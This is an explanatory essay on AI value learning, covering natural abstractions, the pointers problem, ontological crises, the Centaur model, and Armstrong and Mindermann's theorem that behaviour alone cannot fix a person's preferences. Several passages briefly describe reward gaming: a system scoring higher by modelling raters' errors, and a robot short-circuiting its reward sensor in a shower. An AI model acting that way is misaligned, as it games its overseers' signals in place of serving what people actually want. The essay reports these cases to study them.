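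A commenter on *The Plan* gives an example of a fact with no simple explanation. Methanol freezes at −98 °C, and a molecular simulation can reproduce this, but too many causes interact for anyone to explain simply why it isn't −96 °C. Ana's exact words to her colleague may also have no simple explanation, even if her neighbours can predict the gist.

Wentworth and Lorell also say that their theory describes what information a system has to pass around much better than it describes how the system represents it. Whether an embedding is simple depends on that representation. Two systems could carry the same information about Ana, one in a single neuron and the other spread across a billion numbers.

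### Wentworth's estimates

In 2020, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he put the chance that further training on data about what people want would make a system act on those values at 10–20%.

The second number is low because such data are only a proxy for what people want. Suppose people rate a system's answers. The system could score well by using its existing model of human values, but it could score even better by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth hoped the ratings would be good enough for the first strategy to work but too noisy for the system to discover the second. He warned that there might be no level of noise that meets both conditions. Multiplying his two estimates gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10% in the short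 term. He thought the chance might be half that in the long term.

These were one person's guesses, and he has since revised them. He explained that the 70% referred to the inputs to human values, the things people care about, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures. In Ana's case, a predictive system probably has concepts of cigarettes, money and lungs, but it might have no concept of how much each of them matters to her, which someone who wanted to help her would need to know.

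There is little research yet that could replace the guesses with results. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full-time.

### Wanting things that exist only in one's own model

Even the things people care about can be hard to find in someone else's model of the world. Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their own models of the world because the senses don't register them directly. People also want the things themselves, not just the impression of having them. Someone who values other people's happiness wants them to be happy even if he will never meet them or find out whether they are.

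Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, people will rank that world as highly as one without a genocide. If they see a mass grave in a news broadcast, they will rank the world lower, and the AI may conclude that they want genocides kept out of the news. The AI has learned what affects people's estimate of how good the world is, but people care about the world itself.

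Having the AI look past people's estimates to the things they are estimating won't solve the problem if those things don't exist. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses this person's model of the world, because that model includes ghosts, but in the AI's own model the wish doesn't refer to anything.

There are many cases between trees and ghosts. Suppose Ana wants to quit smoking because she wants clean lungs. In her model, lungs are dirty or clean, and every week without a cigarette makes them cleaner. A physiologist's model has tar deposits, damaged cilia, inflammation and a risk of cancer, which improve at different speeds or not at all. A drug that removed the tar but left the cancer risk unchanged might make her lungs clean in one sense and not in another. Before a system can offer her the drug or advise against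 it, it has to decide what "clean" corresponds to, and she may never have had a reason to decide this herself.

Daniel Filan, who interviews Wentworth for AXRP, suggests that if human values are a function that gives each possible world a number, people could solve the problem by giving the function to an AI with better beliefs than theirs and letting the AI apply it. Wentworth replies that the function can't take worlds as its input, because people had values long before they knew that the world consisted of quantum fields. The function takes variables in a human's model of the world, and those need not correspond to anything in particular in the world itself.

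### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) takes up the related problem of what an artificial agent should do when it replaces its model of the world and the new model lacks things that its goal mentions. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of objects and states that a model uses. It is a crisis because the agent can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means in the new model.

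De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. The agent's utility function gives a number to each state in the old model, so he looks for a map that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then evaluate a new state by averaging the old utilities over that distribution. To find this map, de Blanc also uses a second map from the old model to the new one. A computer program adjusts both maps until the two models, when translated through them, make predictions about the agent's movements and sensations that match as closely as possible.

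De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The program found several solutions, and the table uses the best from ten runs. The last column, which is not part of his example, shows the same map applied to an agent whose goal was the third of the four old locations.

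| New location | Old location it translates to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's own goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to the fourth location and treats the middle one as half a success. This is defensible, but it would be just as defensible to keep the third location from the left as the goal. The right-hand end has a clear translation because the agent can see when it is there. The third location never looked any different from the second, so the other goal has no equally clear translation.

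Human wishes are often of the second kind, and the models involved differ far more than a corridor of four locations differs from one of five. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His agent also starts with its goal and both models written down. A system that models Ana's molecules would first have to work out her own model of the world, because cigarettes, quitting and clean lungs are defined in that model.

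### The person's whole inner world

Charlie Steiner draws a similar conclusion about value learning in *The AI is the model*. He uses "native ontology" for the basic objects and quantities that an AI's best predictive model is written in. If Steiner wants to go to the gym, the AI should be able to find this out by looking at the atoms, but no state of the native ontology is the thing he wants. He can want to go to the gym only in a more abstract model that contains him as an agent. Steiner says "abstraction is contagious" because this model must also contain going and gyms.

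A description of Ana's preferences would quickly require many other concepts. To represent her wanting to quit smoking, the model needs the concepts of cigarettes, smoking, and a habit that a person can give up. If she also wants her colleague to stop worrying about her, the model needs to represent the colleague and the colleague's worries. Steiner compares the resulting set of concepts to an *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick's umwelt consists mostly of things to climb and warm mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature. To represent what a person wants, an AI would need a model of the person's whole umwelt.

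Steiner once hoped that value learning would extract something compact, like a utility function that an engineer could plug into a separate planning system. He now thinks a utility function over complete histories of the world, if it could exist at all, would be far too large to construct or use. The planner would have to keep querying the abstract model of the person, so planning and values would no longer be separate parts. He also denies that there is one true utility function for the system to find.

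If Steiner is right, Ana's preferences are probably not a small component that someone could find and remove, even in a model that contains all of them. In 2020, Wentworth thought researchers might find a few neurons that correspond to human values, but he expected the real embedding to be more complicated and said that nobody knew what type of mathematical object to look for. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by Wentworth and Lorell, compares values to a fictional character. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but people can know things about him and learn more, and that knowledge helps them make predictions. Searching for values of that kind would mean looking for a consistent pattern in how people think and talk.

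If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, Steiner's problem would be much smaller. Any efficient learner would already have concepts of gyms, shops and colleagues, so the system wouldn't need to reconstruct Ana's umwelt from nothing. It would only have to learn the parts that are peculiar to her or to humans.

### Models that already predict people

Psychologists can now examine a fairly general predictor of human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a computational model that can simulate a participant in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. Centaur was trained on Psych-101, a dataset of over ten million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* lists risk-taking, reward learning and moral dilemmas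 among the experiments' topics.

The researchers rewrote all these experiments as text, then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict what each participant chose. Pirolli's critical commentary *Not Even Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that Centaur outperformed every specialised model that psychologists had built for individual tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) adds that it did better than the original Llama, including on tasks absent from its training data. In one test, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of artificial agents' responses, so it seems to have learned something specific to humans.

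This doesn't make it a model of what any particular person wants. The data include about 170 choices per participant, mostly in tasks that someone else designed. In a typical reward-learning experiment, the instructions tell people to collect as many points as they can, so the text given to Centaur already states the goal. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), also notes that the data contain little information about individual differences. A model trained on these data might predict quite well what smokers do in a laboratory gambling task but be unable to predict whether Ana wants to quit.

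Centaur didn't explain its own predictions either. The team that built it showed how to use it to find an explanation, in a task where people chose between options that several experts had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had proposed that participants switched between two rules of thumb. The team looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this explanation didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the option with fewer positive ratings overall because a more reliable expert liked it. The team concluded that people weigh the two rules against each other, and wrote a short model that a person could understand and that predicted as well as Centaur. They could tell from Centaur's accuracy that they had missed something, but they had to work out for themselves what it was. The result also describes only how people decide, since the study took for granted what they were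 trying to get.

Psychologists disagree about whether Centaur models the mind at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's creators take its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that its underlying processes resemble human cognition, and that its internal representations seemed to align more closely with human behaviour as training went on. Pirolli thinks it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". If he is right, Centaur is an early example of a system that predicts people without modelling how they think, though it is far from predicting everything they do.

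### Do different learners end up with the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think there is already ample evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Researchers have looked inside neural networks and found many concepts that humans recognise. They can also sometimes graft part of one network onto another, or merge two networks, and get a network that still works. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that modern networks are converging on common representations.

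Some image-recognition networks, however, rely more on texture than on shape, though shape seems far more natural to people. One explanation is that those networks learned from still pictures, whereas humans evolved seeing things move. Wentworth adds that the networks' design favours repeating patterns such as textures. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that a learner's design and data can shift its concepts. A system that learned about people from their molecules would differ from humans in both design and data.

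A commenter on *The Plan* expects human and machine concepts to differ most where they matter most for values. "Love" and "humour" may be natural for humans because of how human brains work, and a machine with another architecture might have no use for them. This would fit Wentworth's later estimates, in which he is confident about the things people care about and much less confident about values. He also acknowledges in AXRP that a system can perform well without any recognisable concepts. It could in principle encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, and its insides would look like noise. He expects training to favour more robust solutions, but that depends on how training works and can't be established from the system's accuracy alone.

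A further weakness of nearly all the evidence about concepts like wanting is that it comes from language models, which learn from text in which people constantly write about what they and others want. A system that has to predict the next word after "She threw the pack away because she" needs some representation of wanting, whether or not wanting is a natural abstraction. Centaur began as a language model and was then trained on ten million choices described in English. If researchers found a direction in its activation space for "this person wants to quit", they would learn that the concept is useful for predicting people who talk about wants. The evidence that trees are a natural abstraction is better, because a network can learn about trees from photographs, although people chose what to photograph.

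A system that learned about people purely from physics would also encounter this talk, since it would have to predict the sound waves that leave Ana's mouth when her colleague asks about smoking. It might form a concept of wanting in the process, just as a language model starts with meaningless symbols and learns something about what they mean by learning to predict them. But a language model has only the text, so it has to infer whatever produced the words. A system with a scan of Ana's brain can trace the sounds back to the cells that caused them, so it doesn't need to learn what the sounds mean.

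## Can preferences be deduced from complete knowledge of behaviour?

A system with no concept of wanting could still use its model of Ana as a source of data. It could simulate her outside the shop, at home, on holiday, with a cold or with the shop shut for a month, and record what she did each time. With enough computation, it could cover every situation, write down her complete policy, and then try to work out from that policy what she wants.

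In the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines someone with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. That person has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the human wants. This is the easy version of the problem because real observers have much less information, but Christiano thought that even this version was wide open.

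Even a perfectly accurate model of Ana only enables a machine to do what Ana does, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, isn't enough to do better on her behalf. For that, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which determines which parts of her behaviour it should discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". In a narrow task such as driving across town, people are close enough to rational for a crude error model to work, but he doubts that one would work for running a company or designing a city. He thinks any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what the modelling was meant to find.

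### Every reward function fits

In Armstrong and Mindermann's formalization, an observer knows Ana's policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Their first theorem shows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. It also shows that every planner that can output the policy does so for some reward function.

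To prove the first part, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Suppose Ana's reward function gives +1 for owning a lighthouse and 0 for everything else. A planner that ignores this reward function and sends her to the shop and then to the bin fits her behaviour perfectly. So even her complete policy doesn't rule out any reward function. The second part is true by the definition of "can output".

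Two milder kinds of ambiguity were already familiar in IRL. Doubling every reward, or adding one to all of them, leaves both the best actions and the order of preference unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless. A person's behaviour in one environment may also fit several reward functions, but if the person is perfectly rational, an observer can narrow these down by watching them in other environments. Watching Ana in other environments doesn't help when her planner is unknown, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

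In terms of probability, an observer who wants to use Bayes' rule has to calculate how likely Ana's policy is under each reward function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

This requires $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before any evidence. A reward for buying cigarettes is likely if the observer thinks people usually do what is best for them, and less likely if the observer thinks they often give in to cravings. Ana's behaviour doesn't determine which view is right.

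Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is.

The comparison needs some care, because "Ana wants to quit" looks like an ordinary statement of fact. Someone could accept it and still think she ought to carry on smoking. The "ought" comes in with the planner. Calling her purchase a lapse means that, given what she wants, she should not have made it, and this applies a standard of rationality to her. The observer needs such a standard to infer what she wants from what she does. Dennett and the stricter realist disagree about whether there is also a fact about her wishes independent of any standard, and the theorem is compatible with both views.

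### What a wrong guess can cost

An observer that can't identify Ana's reward function may also be unable to find a safe way of helping her. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) supports this with a theorem about machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could bake cakes instead, but the reading for cakes might be the faulty one and the reading for the shower correct. Without some assumption about which faults are possible, the robot can't know what to do.

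Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people by treating a person's actual policy as a corrupted version of the policy that would be best for them. The theorem defines regret as the difference between the reward a machine obtains and the most it could have obtained. It states that for any policy the machine follows, there is some possible reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

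The proof pairs each reward function $R$ with its negative. Let $V$ be the total reward that the machine obtains according to $R$, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could obtain. According to $-R$, the machine obtains $-V$ and the best possible total is $-m$. The two regrets therefore add up to

$$(M - V) + (-m + V) = M - m.$$

If two numbers add up to $M - m$, at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Choosing the $R$ for which $M - m$ is greatest gives the result. The machine can't avoid this by adapting to whichever reward function is correct, because the evidence is the same in both cases.

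For example, suppose a machine can either suggest a different street to Ana or fetch her a pack of cigarettes. If she wants to quit, suggesting the street is worth +1 and fetching the pack is worth −1. If she wants to smoke, the values are reversed. A machine that always suggests the street has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no policy guarantees less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about the proportion of the attainable reward that a machine loses. If the machine knows only that one of two states is rewarded, it can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of that reward.

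This is a bound on the worst case. A machine with good reason to be 99% sure that Ana wants to quit should suggest the street rather than toss a coin, despite the small chance of a regret of 2. The question is whether anything could justify that confidence.

### Five decompositions of one policy

The table gives five decompositions of Ana's policy. Each cell contains the reward for what she does, followed by the reward for the alternative.

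| Planner | Buys / walks past | Bins the pack / keeps it | Says she wants to quit / says she is happy | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs Ana's policy whatever the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: picks the higher number | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Help her buy packs and bin them |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lower number | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Get her to do the opposite in all three situations |
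| Sensible: picks the higher number, but the lower one where cigarettes are on sale | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | Steer her past the shop |
| Sign-flipped: picks the lower number, but the higher one where cigarettes are on sale | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | Buy her cigarettes and keep them out of the bin |

The first three decompositions are degenerate: they fit the policy perfectly but don't sensibly describe what Ana wants. Anyone can construct them for any policy without knowing anything about the person. The greedy one is the account in which Ana loves buying and binning.

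In the sensible decomposition, which Ana's neighbours would give, she wants to quit but is impulsive near cigarettes. The sign-flipped decomposition reverses every reward and also the planner. On this account, Ana wants to smoke. She acts on this wish at the shop, but at home she reliably does the opposite of what she wants, and when a colleague asks about smoking she reliably says the opposite of the truth. This description is bizarre, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour as the sensible one.

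The indifferent planner with zero reward is equivalent to the mechanistic description of Ana. The planner's program could be a simulation of her neurons that accepts a reward function as input and never uses it. A system that predicts her from her neurons therefore already has a decomposition that fits her behaviour perfectly, and according to that decomposition she wants nothing. The system does not need another one to predict her. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict behaviour, and a "preference stance", which they take to find out what someone wants and satisfy it.

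### Why simplicity doesn't single out the sensible one

Many fields have theorems like the first one, and they are usually easy to get around. A thousand sunrises are logically compatible with the sun failing to rise next Tuesday, but scientists prefer the simpler hypothesis that it will keep rising. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler decompositions of Ana's policy doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, where simplicity is measured by the Kolmogorov complexity of the pair $(p, R)$.

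Their argument starts from any pair that fits Ana's policy and turns it into a degenerate one in a few short steps. To obtain the indifferent decomposition, run the planner on the reward function to get the policy $\pi$, build the planner $p_\pi$ that always outputs $\pi$, and attach a reward of zero:

$$(p, R) \rightarrow \pi \rightarrow p_\pi \rightarrow (p_\pi, 0).$$

To obtain the greedy decomposition, use the policy to define a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else, and attach the greedy planner $p_g$:

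$$(p, R) \rightarrow \pi \rightarrow R_\pi \rightarrow (p_g, R_\pi).$$

Negating both halves of this pair gives the anti-greedy decomposition, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The negative of a planner is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so the two minus signs cancel and the policy stays the same.

Each step is easy to program. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop over the possible actions and a comparison that remembers the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c*-reasonable if each of these conversions, and the double negation of any pair, lengthens the shortest program by at most $c$ bits. A language is reasonable if $c$ is intuitively small.

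Suppose the simplest pair that fits Ana's policy, whatever that pair is, has a program a billion bits long, and $c$ is 1,000. The conversions turn it into each of the three degenerate pairs, so each of those has a program of at most 1,000,001,000 bits. All three are therefore within 1,000 bits of the minimum, which is Proposition 7.

Proposition 8 negates both $p$ and $R$ in the sensible pair. Since $-p(-R) = p(R)$, the negated pair fits the behaviour whenever the sensible pair does, and their complexities differ by at most $c$.

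But these propositions don't establish that a simplicity prior would choose wrongly. Under the Solomonoff prior, a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable. A bound of 1,000 bits therefore allows the prior to overwhelmingly favour either the sensible pair or a degenerate one. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the prior would choose it over the three degenerate ones.

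The sign-flipped pair is harder to exclude in this way, because it doesn't have to be written as the original pair with two minus signs added. "Pick the highest number, but the lowest where cigarettes are on sale" is as long as "pick the lowest number, but the highest where cigarettes are on sale". Likewise, a reward function that gives −1 for smoking is about as long as one that gives +1. Which pair is shorter could depend on accidents of the language, such as whether its command for finding a maximum is shorter than its command for finding a minimum, and Ana's health shouldn't depend on such accidents.

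### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann also make the stronger claim that sensible decompositions are considerably more complex than degenerate ones. They state this as Conjecture 9 and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and they point out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

Their main argument is that a sensible decomposition contains a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, even though the digits were irrelevant. A sensible decomposition of these people's behaviour would have to include the size of this effect, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how susceptible each person is, along with the same details for every other bias in every situation.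 This can be hard to program even though people judge one another's lapses easily. People also recognise faces easily, and programming computers to do that took decades.

They add that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, which suggests that the policy leaves many choices open. They also say that philosophers and economists have looked for a general rule for thousands of years without success. The long search is weak evidence about program length, because a short program can be very hard to find, just as a simple rule behind a sequence of digits can be hard to guess.

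The argument from information has a gap too. Ana's behaviour is extremely complicated, so a complicated sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate it. If her brain contains something like a set of wishes and a flawed process for acting on them, the shortest program for her policy might work by applying that process to those wishes. The sensible pair would then be close to the minimum complexity, and Conjecture 9 would be false.

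A reasonable reply is that the sensible pair determines how far each of Ana's actions falls short of the best one by her own standards. The shortfall is large at the shop and zero at home. In the indifferent and greedy decompositions it is zero everywhere, and in the anti-greedy one it is the same everywhere. So the program for the sensible pair must contain enough information to produce both the policy and a complicated list of shortfalls. Unless some short rule derives that list from the policy, the program must be longer than one for the policy alone. Nobody has found such a rule, which is evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

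This dispute matters less than one might expect, because the simplicity prior would not single out Ana's wishes even if the shortest program for her policy contained them as a separate part. If the program has a million candidate parts, 20 bits are enough to specify any of them, whether right or wrong. The prior would therefore rank the sensible pair near the top, together with other pairs of about the same length, including its sign-flipped version.

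The same construction works in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, but a degenerate alternative has no starting conditions and a single law, that exactly this history happens. Nobody concludes that Occam's razor is useless in physics, so the argument may also seem to prove too much. However, physicists can set up new starting conditions in a laboratory, and a law that merely lists one history predicts nothing about them. Ana's policy already covers every situation, so no further experiment on her behaviour could count against the indifferent planner. A physicist who only wanted correct predictions could also accept an odd division between laws and starting conditions, whereas someone who wants to help Ana needs the right division between planner and reward.

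### Attempts to repair the simplicity prior

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in some programming languages. Someone could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of Ana and every other pair requires an enormous program. No agreed definition of a reasonable language rules this out. Their own definition may look rigged, since it mentions exactly the operations that the proof needs.

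A less artificial proposal is to use a language with built-in commands for cravings, habits and regrets. The sensible account would then be much shorter, and Conjecture 9 might well be false in that language. But Propositions 7 and 8 would still hold, provided that attaching a zero and reversing a sign remained easy. The degenerate pairs would also get shorter, because a program could generate the sensible pair and convert it into them. For the propositions to fail, a language has to make some very elementary operations difficult, and choosing such a language because it gives the right answer about Ana requires already knowing that answer.

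Another idea is to count running time as well as length. The greedy planner looks inefficient, because it has to check the reward for each possible action, and each check requires running Ana's policy. With 50 possible actions, it would simulate her 50 times to find out what she does once. Appendix A of the paper considers two measures that take this into account:

$$Kt = \ell(p) + \ell(R) + \log t, \qquad KT = \ell(p) + \ell(R) + t,$$

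where $\ell$ is the length of a program and $t$ is the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function. Under the first measure, simulating Ana 50 times instead of once adds less than six bits if the logarithm is to base 2. Under the second, the penalty could be enormous.

Neither measure removes the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward function and so takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also survive if planners can read the reward function's program instead of just receiving its values. The planner then checks whether the program has the form "run this policy and give 1 if the action matches", and if so, runs the policy once and outputs the result. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this, and their opponents could refuse to let planners read programs. That restriction would exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs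 under the second measure but leave the indifferent pair, which corresponds to the mechanistic model.

Some people have suggested limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone. The first limit favours the greedy planner, which is about as simple as a planner can be, and the second favours the zero reward. Others have proposed that the planner and reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them. For instance, Ana could be modelled as an indifferent mechanism that wants nothing on weekdays and as someone who wants exactly what she does at weekends. Choosing the right division of her behaviour can split the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion. The sign-flipped pair also passes the test whenever the sensible pair does, because reversing signs barely changes the complexity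 of either part.

A more promising objection is that the account Ana's neighbours give generalises to new situations, such as the shop closing. This would help an observer who has seen only part of her behaviour to work out her policy, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting the observer already knows her policy. The sign-flipped account would also generalise equally well, since the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation.

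One could reply that the sensible account generalises to what Ana would do if she were no longer impulsive, which her policy doesn't cover. But the policy partly covers this, because it includes what she would do after taking a drug that made her walk past the shop. The neighbours would say that the drug removed her impulsiveness and let her act on her real wish. Someone who thought she loved buying cigarettes would say that it took away one of her pleasures. Both descriptions fit her behaviour with and without the drug.

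We could also require the reward function to predict behaviour directly, so that people usually do whatever has the higher reward. In the table, the higher reward matches what Ana does in two of three situations on the sensible account and in only one on the sign-flipped account. This requirement therefore separates the two, which simplicity couldn't do. But the greedy account beats them both, because it matches in all three. We would also need some reason to think that buying cigarettes is the exception.

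Armstrong and Mindermann call the idea that people usually do what they want a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want, or what counts as rational for them, that observation alone can't supply. They conclude that value learning needs some normative assumptions, and they hope that a few simple ones would let data determine the rest. People constantly judge one another's wishes and lapses, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

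### How researchers recover rewards anyway

Many researchers infer reward functions from behaviour, and some prove that the answer is unique. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because they fix the planner in advance. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the key assumption of traditional IRL is that the agent maximises utility. To allow for mistakes, researchers usually add random noise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a model in which a random error shifts the value of each of two options before a person compares them, so she sometimes picks the worse one, especially when they are close in value. Ana doesn't fit this model well, because she makes the same mistake in the same place every evening. An observer who assumes random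 errors will conclude that she wants to buy cigarettes.

Even with a fixed planner, the answer may not be unique. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that several reward functions often fit equally well however much data the observer has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found conditions that remove nearly all of this ambiguity. They assume entropy-regularised behaviour, which means that the person favours better actions but chooses with some randomness. An observer can then recover her reward function up to a constant if it sees how she acts on the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or when she discounts the future at two different rates.

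A small illustration, which is not from their paper, shows how this works and where it stops. Suppose buying a pack gives Ana an immediate reward $r$ and a cost $k$ the next day, and that she multiplies the next day's costs by a discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose also that the natural logarithm of the odds that she buys is the net value of buying:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{buys})}{P(\text{walks past})} = r - \gamma k.$$

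If she buys 88% of the time when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 77% of the time when it is 0.9, the left-hand side is about 2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Either number alone would fit infinitely many combinations of $r$ and $k$. Together they give $k = 2$ and $r = 3$, so the observer concludes that buying is worth 3 to her at the time and −2 later.

Now suppose a craving raises the odds of buying but is not part of what she wants. If its contribution is $b$, the right-hand side becomes $r + b - \gamma k$, and the same data give $r + b = 3$. It could be that $r$ is 3, $b$ is 0 and she enjoys buying cigarettes, or that $r$ is −1, $b$ is 4 and she would rather not buy them, but the craving overwhelms her. More discount factors would give more equations, but $r$ and $b$ would appear in each only as a sum. Covering the shop's sign might make her buy less often, but this could mean either that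 the craving had weakened or that buying is less enjoyable without the sign.

The observer could separate the two if it knew $b$. In some cases, knowing a person's bias makes her behaviour more informative than a rational person's would be. *Human irrationality* illustrates this with someone who has to pass near a hole to reach either of two rewards.

A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. The over-optimistic person in *Human irrationality* (2021) takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer can infer her preference from this only if it already knows that she is over-optimistic.

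Ana's impulsiveness might be hyperbolic discounting, in which immediate rewards count disproportionately more than even slightly delayed ones. Behavioural scientists have found considerable evidence that people discount this way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses what an observer can infer about such people. It defines the ambiguity of a reward function relative to a behavioural model, the assumed rule connecting rewards to behaviour. Two reward functions are indistinguishable under a model if they lead to the same policy. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting could therefore explain Ana's purchase as a lapse, but her policy wouldn't show that the assumption was correct.

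No simple model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they analyse the three models that most IRL algorithms use (perfect optimality and two forms of noisy optimality). These models tolerate some kinds of error, but a slightly wrong discount factor or a slightly wrong assumption about how actions affect the world can ruin the result.

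In the longer study, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if one of the three models is correct and the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. This guarantee does not extend to new environments, where Armstrong and Mindermann hoped a reward function would be more useful than imitation. Skalse and Abate think that a fully correct model of how preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Christiano had similarly guessed that describing human imperfections would be no easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

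Economists face the same problem when they try to judge from people's choices what would make them better off. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that an analyst can recover certain utilities by assuming a particular model of how people ration their attention and adopting some conventions that fix the scale. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) discusses three other models of imperfect choice for which this fails. Even when the analyst knows what a person would pick from every possible menu, a model that fits in one version generally fits in others too, and the analyst still has to decide which version to use for judging the person's welfare.

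Some economists have proposed using data other than choices to decide between competing models. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest something similar. In their example, a poker player's move fits two opposite motives, but her algorithm might reveal which one she has. For Ana, such data would be a record of what happens in her brain between seeing the sign and buying the pack.

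## Does knowing how the brain works supply what behaviour lacks?

A system with a mechanistic model of Ana can see what happens in her brain as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show why this might help.

### Alice's call

Alice and Bob are playing Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, so she has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of 990 possible pairs, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

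She may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but for each there is a short program that makes her call.

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Estimate in this hand | About 99.9% | Low, because Bob seems confident |
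| Calls if the estimate is | Above one half | Below one half |

Anyone who could read Alice's program would know whether she was calling to win or to lose, but Armstrong and Mindermann add that the reader must be sure a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really means that. Nothing in a human brain has a name, so the reader would have to work out what each "symbol" stands for.

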